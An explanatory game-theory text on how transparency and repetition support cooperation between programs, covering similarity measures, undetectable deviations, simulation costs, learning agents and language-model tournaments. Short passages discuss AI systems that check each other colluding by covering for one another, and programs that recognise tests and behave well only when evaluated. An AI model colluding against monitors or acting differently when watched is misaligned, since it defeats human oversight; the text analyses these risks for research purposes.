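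In the simplest example, each author chooses only a threshold, and the program cooperates if the number it receives is no higher than that threshold. The number is the difference between the two thresholds plus random noise between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each program. If Alice chooses 0.5 and Bob chooses 0.75, the difference is 0.25. Alice's program cooperates when its noise is at most 0.25, which happens 25 percent of the time, and Bob's cooperates when its noise is at most 0.5, which happens 50 percent of the time.

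If both players choose a threshold of 1, both always cooperate. Suppose Alice lowers hers by a small amount x to defect sometimes. This also makes the programs look less alike, so her program defects with probability 2x and Bob's with probability x. With the example's temptation payoff of 4 instead of 5, Alice gains 2x from her own defections and loses 3x from Bob's, so her score falls from 3 to 3 − x.

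With a temptation payoff of 5, however, she would average 3 + x − 2x², which is more than 3 for small x, so full cooperation is no longer an equilibrium. The highest threshold both can choose in equilibrium is 2/3. Each program then cooperates two-thirds of the time and averages about 2.56 points.

The shape of the noise also matters. Oesterheld and colleagues consider noise that follows a bell curve, with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0. In equilibrium, both programs use the same threshold, which can't be higher than the value at which the curve peaks, so they cooperate at most half the time.

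A different way of measuring similarity can support many more outcomes. Oesterheld and colleagues prove a folk theorem like Tennenholtz's for programs that read each other's code. Every outcome that gives both players at least their minimax payoffs is an equilibrium under some measure. Their proof uses a measure that equals 0 if both players submit the agreed programs and 1 if either submits anything else. The programs receive very little information, but whoever calculates the number has to check them as strictly as CliqueBot would.

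That measure can also support unfair outcomes, because it may treat two different programs as a perfect match. Oesterheld and colleagues rule out such outcomes for symmetric games in which each player's action adds a fixed amount to each payoff, whatever the other player does. They require a measure that treats both players alike and rates no program as more similar to a given program than its own copy. It must also let an author make a program look as different as possible without restricting how it plays. Both players then get equal payoffs in any equilibrium where no other equilibrium makes one player better off without making the other worse off. If Alice were getting less than Bob, she could do better by submitting a copy of his program. The theorem covers the prisoner's dilemma with a temptation payoff of 4, but not 5.

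### Learning to cooperate with similar programs

Oesterheld and colleagues also tested whether neural networks could learn this kind of cooperation. A network that reads another network's full contents needs an input at least as large as itself, which makes it much harder to train than a network that reads a single number.

The researchers made the prisoner's dilemma more complex by replacing its two moves with a range of mathematical functions. A network cooperated more the closer its chosen function was to one target, and defected more the closer it was to another. Mutual cooperation scored −1 and mutual defection −5. The researchers trained two networks in turn, adjusting each to score better against the other.

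In 26 runs that started from random networks, the players generally ended in mutual defection, with an average score of −5.26. Cooperating with similar networks improves a network's score only if the other network already does the same, so neither network could gain by cooperating first.

In another 28 runs, the researchers first trained each network to do well against both an exact copy of itself and randomly generated networks. Each network learned to cooperate when the difference was small and to defect as the difference grew. After the two networks trained against each other, 26 of the 28 runs ended in partial cooperation. The average score across all 28 runs was −2.77, a little closer to mutual cooperation than to mutual defection.

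The result is encouraging, but the networks quickly unlearned some of the almost full cooperation they showed after the initial training. Practising against random networks also prepares them poorly for a network that someone has trained to exploit others. Oesterheld and colleagues warn that their method may produce networks that cooperate with opponents too different from themselves.

### Acting on a belief about the other program

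Duclaux and colleagues use a more general model in which each program receives a belief about its opponent, meaning a list of possible programs with a probability for each. A **transparency map** determines which belief each submitted program gives its opponent. The players have full transparency if the map always assigns probability 1 to the right program, and they learn nothing about each other if it produces the same belief for every program.

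A program then needs a rule for acting on uncertain information. In Duclaux and colleagues' model, it considers each possible opponent separately and adds up the probabilities of those it would cooperate with. It cooperates if the total reaches a threshold called its caution. Suppose DUPOC, which defects unless it can prove that its opponent will cooperate, is given a 70 percent probability that its opponent is another DUPOC and a 30 percent probability that it is DefectBot. It would cooperate only with the other DUPOC, so the total is 0.7, and it cooperates if its caution is 0.7 or lower.

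DUPOC can now be exploited. If the opponent is really DefectBot, DUPOC gets 0 points even though every proof it found was correct. The proofs also show only what each possible opponent would do if it knew it was facing this DUPOC. The real opponent may be unsure of this and act differently.

### Changes that the other player can't see

Partial information doesn't help if both players have **undetectable deviations**, meaning that each can always swap in a lookalike program that takes whatever action they want. As described earlier, Duclaux and colleagues proved that only the ordinary game's pure Nash equilibria then remain, as long as neither player randomises.

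The proof is short:

1. Suppose Alice's and Bob's programs are in equilibrium, and consider the action that would be best for Alice given what Bob's program does.
2. Alice can submit a lookalike that takes this action.
3. Bob's program receives the same belief as before, so it makes the same move as before.
4. Alice would therefore gain by switching unless her program was already making a best reply. The same is true of Bob, so their actions form a Nash equilibrium of the ordinary game.

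A player can deviate undetectably even when the other player learns a lot about its program. Suppose there are eight programs in four pairs, and the two programs in each pair always make opposite moves. If Bob learns which pair Alice's program belongs to, he narrows eight possibilities to two, but he knows nothing about whether it will cooperate.

### How much transparency is enough?

Duclaux and colleagues tested how cooperation depends on transparency, using the same eight programs and the same payoffs (3, 2, 0 and −1) as in their population simulations. They made all the programs equally cautious. Each program's belief about its opponent assigned the most probability to programs that resembled the real opponent. The researchers measured resemblance in two ways, by comparing the programs' moves against all eight opponents and by counting the edits needed to turn one program's code into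 the other's.

They defined the transparency level as the average share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the information removes, from 0 to 1. They increased it in steps of 0.01 and looked for the lowest level at which full cooperation was an equilibrium:

| Caution | Threshold when comparing moves | Threshold when comparing code |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
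| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

When the programs had a caution of 0.8 and the beliefs came from comparing moves, mutual defection was the only equilibrium outcome at a transparency of 0.47. At 0.48, which leaves about as much uncertainty as a choice between three equally likely programs, full cooperation also became possible. At a caution of 1, programs cooperated only when certain, so cooperation required full transparency.

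Duclaux and colleagues also repeated their population simulations at each transparency level. At or above the threshold, every population reached full cooperation, even though mutual defection was still an equilibrium. Below it, populations ended in mutual defection, except in a few narrow ranges where they cycled between programs and cooperated about 20 percent of the time.

Transparency levels measure how much the programs learn, not whether it is useful. Learning which of four opposite pairs an opponent belongs to would count as a transparency level of 0.67, yet it couldn't support cooperation at all. A level of 0.48 also doesn't mean a 48 percent chance of noticing a defection. With these payoffs, the simple detection model gives a threshold of 1/3, regardless of caution.

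The thresholds depend on which programs are in the library, because the players' beliefs are probability distributions over those programs. Duclaux and colleagues also tried libraries of seven, ten and twelve programs, but only at full transparency. With seven or twelve programs, all the simulated populations reached full cooperation, and with ten, 97.5 percent did. Nobody has tested how far changing the library would move the partial-transparency thresholds.

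They also rely on an unproved assumption. Two pairings in the library depend on the bounded consistency problem, the open question of whether proofs that a search fails can fit within the same budget as the search. Duclaux and colleagues assumed that such proofs don't fit. Under the opposite assumption, high transparency still leads to full cooperation, but there is no longer a single threshold. At higher levels of caution, cooperative equilibria also appear in some ranges of low transparency and disappear again before transparency becomes high, so increasing transparency could end cooperation.

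That might be welcome in some settings. When AI systems check each other's work, for example, mutual cooperation could mean covering for each other. Duclaux and colleagues are interested in this case, and suggest that designers should control how much such systems can learn about one another.

### Testing a program without reading it

Black-box testing means running a program on chosen inputs without seeing its code. It is often the only way to examine someone else's program, but the program could still do anything on inputs that nobody tests.

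Suppose Bob runs Alice's program against 1,000 opponents and finds that it always reciprocates cooperation. Alice could have written it to reciprocate against those 1,000 and defect against everyone else. If Bob's own program isn't among the 1,000, he can't tell her program from one that reciprocates with everyone. Duclaux and colleagues give this as an example of undetectable deviations. If Bob can deceive Alice in the same way, the theorem rules out everything except mutual defection, however many tests they run.

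A single test can do better if Alice's program can't distinguish it from the real game, as with grounded FairBot's simulations. This is harder to arrange outside a program game because the test may contain clues that it isn't real. Duclaux and colleagues note that this is a concern with AI systems that can recognise when they are being evaluated.

The simple detection model shows how much these clues matter. Suppose Alice's program always defects in the real game, but recognises a test with probability s and then cooperates. If Bob runs one test and defects when he sees a defection, he catches her program with probability 1 − s. Alice gains nothing by always defecting if s is at most 1/2. One test will usually miss a program that defects only occasionally, so deterring it requires a lower s, at most 1/3.

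If Alice's program recognises 90 percent of tests, Bob can deter both kinds of defection by running seven tests and defecting if any of them shows a defection. This works only if the program recognises each test independently of the others. If the same clue gives away all the tests or none of them, seven tests have only a 10 percent chance of catching a program that defects whenever it doesn't recognise a test, the same as a single test.

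## Is repetition or transparency the better basis for cooperation?

In theory, repetition and transparency allow almost the same outcomes in the prisoner's dilemma. They differ much more in what they require and how they fail. Few players can read each other completely, but many expect to meet again.

### Two folk theorems

According to the folk theorem for repeated games, any average payoffs that meet two conditions can arise in equilibrium if δ, the chance of another round, is high enough. Some combination of the players' actions must be able to produce those payoffs, and each player must get more than their minimax payoff, the lowest that the others can hold them to. With more than two players, making every threat credible requires a mild extra condition.

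The proof extends the argument for grim trigger. The players follow an agreed sequence of moves, and the others punish anyone who departs from it. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, prove a simpler version in which the punishment is to play a Nash equilibrium of the single game for ever. If departing gains a player M points once and then costs L points in every later round, the punishment deters it when

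M ≤ Lδ/(1 − δ).

In the prisoner's dilemma, M and L are both 2, which gives the familiar threshold of δ ≥ 1/2.

Tennenholtz's folk theorem for program games needs no δ, but his players randomise independently. With the usual payoffs this doesn't limit them, because independent choices can produce every possible pair of average payoffs. But if the temptation payoff were 8, players in a repeated game could take turns exploiting each other and average about 4 points each, using their shared history to track whose turn it was. Two programs that randomise independently couldn't both average more than 3.25, so they would need a shared random signal to do as well.

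Neither theorem rules out mutual defection, because players can ignore the extra information that repetition and transparency give them. Duclaux and colleagues prove that in any program game, if each player's action is a best reply to the other's, then programs that always take those actions are a program equilibrium.

Transparency does make it easier to escape from mutual defection. Suppose almost everyone submits DefectBot. DUPOC, which cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will, scores 1 against DefectBot, just as another DefectBot would, and 3 against another DUPOC. No strategy for the repeated game can match this, because to cooperate with a copy of itself, it must at some point cooperate after seeing nothing but defection. A permanent defector produces the same history, so the strategy also cooperates with the defector and scores 0 in that round instead of 1.

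### What each one requires

| | Repetition | Transparency |
|---|---|---|
| Future | Another round has to be likely enough | None needed |
| Information | Players see each other's past moves | Programs receive each other's code before moving |
| Identity | The same partner returns, or a reputation follows players to new partners | The code is authentic, and it is the code that runs |
| Ability | Remembering moves | Comparing code, running it or proving facts about it |
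| A larger temptation payoff | Requires a higher δ | Doesn't affect CliqueBot or DUPOC, but can defeat grounded FairBot |

Repetition is a weaker basis for cooperation when both players know which round is last. Neither has a reason to cooperate in that round, so neither has a reason to cooperate in the round before it, and so on back to the first. Programs that can read each other don't have this problem. If they play exactly ten rounds, either one can find the other's plan to defect in round ten and respond to it from round one.

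A single large stake has a similar effect. Suppose δ is 0.9 and one round multiplies every payoff by 100. Defecting in that round gains 200 points, while the future cooperation it puts at risk is worth only 18. Grim trigger can sustain cooperation in a round worth up to nine times the usual amount. The players can still cooperate in all the other rounds if they plan to defect in the big one. CliqueBot sustains cooperation even in the big round, because an author who submits a defector instead gets 100 points rather than 300. But the larger the stake, the more effort an author can justify putting into tampering with the code.

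Repetition also fails if a player can return under a new identity. A company could let its agent defect, then delete it and start a new copy under another name. Tit for Tat cooperates with newcomers, so each new copy would get 5 points by defecting. Deducting at least 2 points for every new identity would remove the gain, but honest newcomers would lose points too. A program that reads its opponent's code doesn't need this penalty, because the new copy has the same code as the old one.

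Repetition works better than transparency when someone swaps the code after inspection. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023) warn in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* that the other party might supply fake source code or change the real code after sharing it. The victim finds out too late in a single game, but in a repeated game can respond to the defection in the next round, whatever code produced it. Grim trigger therefore still deters the swap when δ is at least 1/2.

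### When looking costs something

Even authentic code may take substantial resources to analyse. Kovařík and colleagues give the example of Alice, who has $100,000 in savings and is considering an AI assistant from a company called Bobble. If the assistant cooperates, she and Bobble gain $25,000 each. If it defects, Bobble takes $150,000, including all her savings. Alice expects this and walks away, so neither gains anything.

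Bobble then shares some of the code, which lets Alice pay $7,000 to simulate the assistant and learn what it will do. The assistant can't tell a simulation from a real interaction. Always simulating is not an equilibrium for Alice. If she always did it, Bobble would always have the assistant cooperate, so she could save $7,000 by trusting it without a simulation, and Bobble would then have it defect.

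Instead, both sides randomise:

- Bobble's assistant defects 7 percent of the time. Simulating saves Alice from a 7 percent chance of losing $100,000, which is worth exactly what it costs.
- Alice simulates five times in six and otherwise trusts the assistant blindly. Defecting earns Bobble $150,000 one time in six, an average of $25,000, the same as cooperating.

Alice gains $16,250 on average and Bobble gains $25,000, so both do better than if she had walked away. But it is also an equilibrium for Alice to walk away from an assistant that would defect.

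If simulating cost $1,000, the assistant would defect 1 percent of the time, but Alice would still simulate five times in six, because how often she simulates depends only on Bobble's payoffs. If simulating cost more than $20,000, she would do better to walk away. Bobble gains the same $25,000 at any price below that, so it has a reason to lower the price only if Alice would otherwise walk away. The follow-up paper *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (2024) notes that someone in Bobble's position might make the assistant easier to understand or subsidise the simulation.

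Kovařík and colleagues prove that when distrust of the simulated player is the only obstacle to a better outcome for both players, easy enough simulation makes that outcome possible. In other games, this transparency can hurt both players by preventing cooperation that depends on privacy. Suppose two people are considering a business in which one of them would protect their profits with a password. If the other could easily simulate the choice of password, they could steal the money, so the two would never start the business.

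Their model also wouldn't produce cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, because it assumes that whoever simulates always makes the best reply, which is to defect. Grounded FairBot avoids this by committing to copy the move it sees, but its author has the same incentive as Alice to skip the check. If computing reduces an author's payoff, even slightly, two grounded FairBots are no longer an equilibrium, because either author could switch to CooperateBot and still score 3 without running a simulation. Two DUPOCs also stop being an equilibrium. Two CliqueBots remain one if the reduction is small, because each defects against any replacement that uses less computing.

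### Using both

Repetition and transparency can support cooperation together when neither is strong enough alone. Suppose Alice and Bob inspect each other's code before every round, and each notices a switch to defection in time with probability α. If Bob notices, he defects in that round. Whether or not he notices in time, he sees Alice's move afterwards and defects for ever. Alice gains nothing by switching when

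(1 − α)(1 − δ) ≤ (R − P)/(T − P) = 1/2.

With no inspection, this requires δ to be at least 1/2, and with no future rounds, it requires α to be at least 1/2. But if both are 0.3, the left side is 0.49, so cooperation holds even though the game lasts only 1.4 rounds on average.

Reading code could also help players recover from mistakes. After an unexpected defection in the ordinary repeated game, a player has to guess whether it was an accident. A player who can read the other's current program can check whether it is still written to cooperate. But if players can rewrite their programs between rounds, the code shows only what a player will do in the current round, and the players still need a reason to keep cooperating in later rounds.

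### Learning between transparent opponents

Improving programs in small steps doesn't reliably lead to cooperation, even if the programs can predict each other. In *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents*, Hutter (2020) had two learning agents play one-shot prisoner's dilemmas with payoffs of 40, 30, 10 and 0, and adjust their policies after each game. Each policy consisted of four probabilities: how often the agent simulated its opponent, and how often it cooperated after simulating cooperation, after simulating defection, and without simulating. Grounded FairBot was one of the policies they could learn.

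Some agents adjusted their policies to score more against the opponent's current policy, as if that policy would never change. These agents always learned to defect. Even when Hutter started them close to grounded FairBot, cooperation began to decline after a few hundred adjustments. The starting policies sometimes defected at random, which set off retaliation, so each agent could gain slightly by simulating less and cooperating unconditionally. As the agents simulated less, they had less reason to reward each other's cooperation, and eventually they defected.

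Agents that anticipated each other's learning did much better. They used a method from *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2017), in which an agent predicts how its opponent will adjust and changes its own behaviour to steer that adjustment in its favour. When the agents planned for adjustments about three times as large as the real ones, they were almost certain to cooperate and averaged 29.8 of the 30 points possible for mutual cooperation. Planning for adjustments 30 times as large lowered the average to 23.9.

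Hutter found similar results for agents learning to play the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Transparency and repetition both make cooperative equilibria possible, but agents that treat their opponent as fixed don't find them in either setting.

The method was less successful in chicken, where two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. The payoffs were the same, except that both lost 30 points if neither swerved. An agent that planned three times as far ahead as its opponent averaged 33 points and left the opponent with 9.8. When both planned that far ahead, they averaged only about 21 each, although they would have scored 30 each if both had swerved. In some versions, agents that planned for very large adjustments both drove straight on, each predicting that the other would swerve. Anticipating an opponent's learning therefore works well when both players want the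 same outcome, but when they prefer different ones, each may try to force the other to yield.

### Experiments with language models

Tewolde and colleagues compared repetition with several other ways of supporting cooperation. They tested six language models, all from 2025 or earlier, in the prisoner's dilemma and three other games where self-interest undermines cooperation. They instructed each model to maximise its own points. Every model played with every other, and each combination ran three times.

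In the repeated games, δ was 0.8 and the models saw the last three rounds. The other mechanisms worked as follows:

- **Reputation:** players change partners every round but see their partner's record. A fuller version also shows the records of that partner's earlier partners.
- **Mediation:** players may hand their move to a mediator whose plan is public.
- **Contracts:** players agree on binding payments. For example, anyone who defects against a cooperator might have to pay compensation.

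The models proposed the mediators and contracts themselves and voted on which to use. The table gives average payoffs across the four games, scaled so that 0 is the payoff if everyone defects and 1 is the payoff if everyone cooperates. The last column shows the result after a simulation in which higher-scoring models became more common.

| Mechanism | All models equally common | After selection |
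|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation | 0.32 | – |
| Reputation, fuller records | 0.23 | – |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Repetition was much less effective when partners changed, even though, in theory, a full enough record can sustain cooperation. In the reputation games, the models cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no record yet. The gap between repetition and mediation is less certain, because the margins of error overlap, and it almost disappeared after selection.

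Varying δ between 0.7 and 0.9 made little difference to repeated play in the prisoner's dilemma. This fits the theory, because with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, grim trigger can sustain cooperation when δ is at least 1/2, and every value tested was above that. A better test would include values below 1/2. In the reputation games, however, cooperation was higher when δ was lower, the opposite of what the theory predicts.

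None of these mechanisms let the models read each other's strategies, and Tewolde and colleagues leave games with open source code to future work. Mediation comes closest to this kind of transparency. Suppose the mediator cooperates for both players if both hand over their moves, and defects for a player who does so alone. Handing over a move then has the same effect as submitting CliqueBot, but nobody has to analyse any code, and the players can't change their moves afterwards. The good results for mediation are therefore encouraging for transparency when a trusted third party can do the checking.

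*The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) tested nine readable strategies, each a short document in plain English. In each round, one player could share a sum equally with the other or keep it all. The language model Claude Opus 4.6 read both players' documents and decided what that player's strategy required. The seven strategies that responded to the other player's document took the top seven places, followed by always sharing and then always taking.

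The winner, Mirror, shares if and only if the other player would share with it. When two Mirrors meet, both sharing and both taking are consistent with their instructions, which don't determine which will happen. Claude decided that they would share, without needing a proof like the one that two DUPOCs rely on.

But the game made cooperation unusually attractive. Glass assumed that extra money matters less the more a player has, so with a sum of 60, a share was worth about five times as much to the player who received it as to the player who gave it. If each player takes both roles, the payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma of about 7.5, 6.9, 4.1 and 3.4, where a player gains only 0.7 points by exploiting a cooperator and loses 3.4 if the other player stops cooperating. Claude also applied each document as written, so no player could show one strategy and use another. The tournament is reasonable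 evidence that a language model can make conditional cooperation work between strategies written in ordinary language, but it didn't test whether transparency does better than repetition, or what happens when players can cheat.
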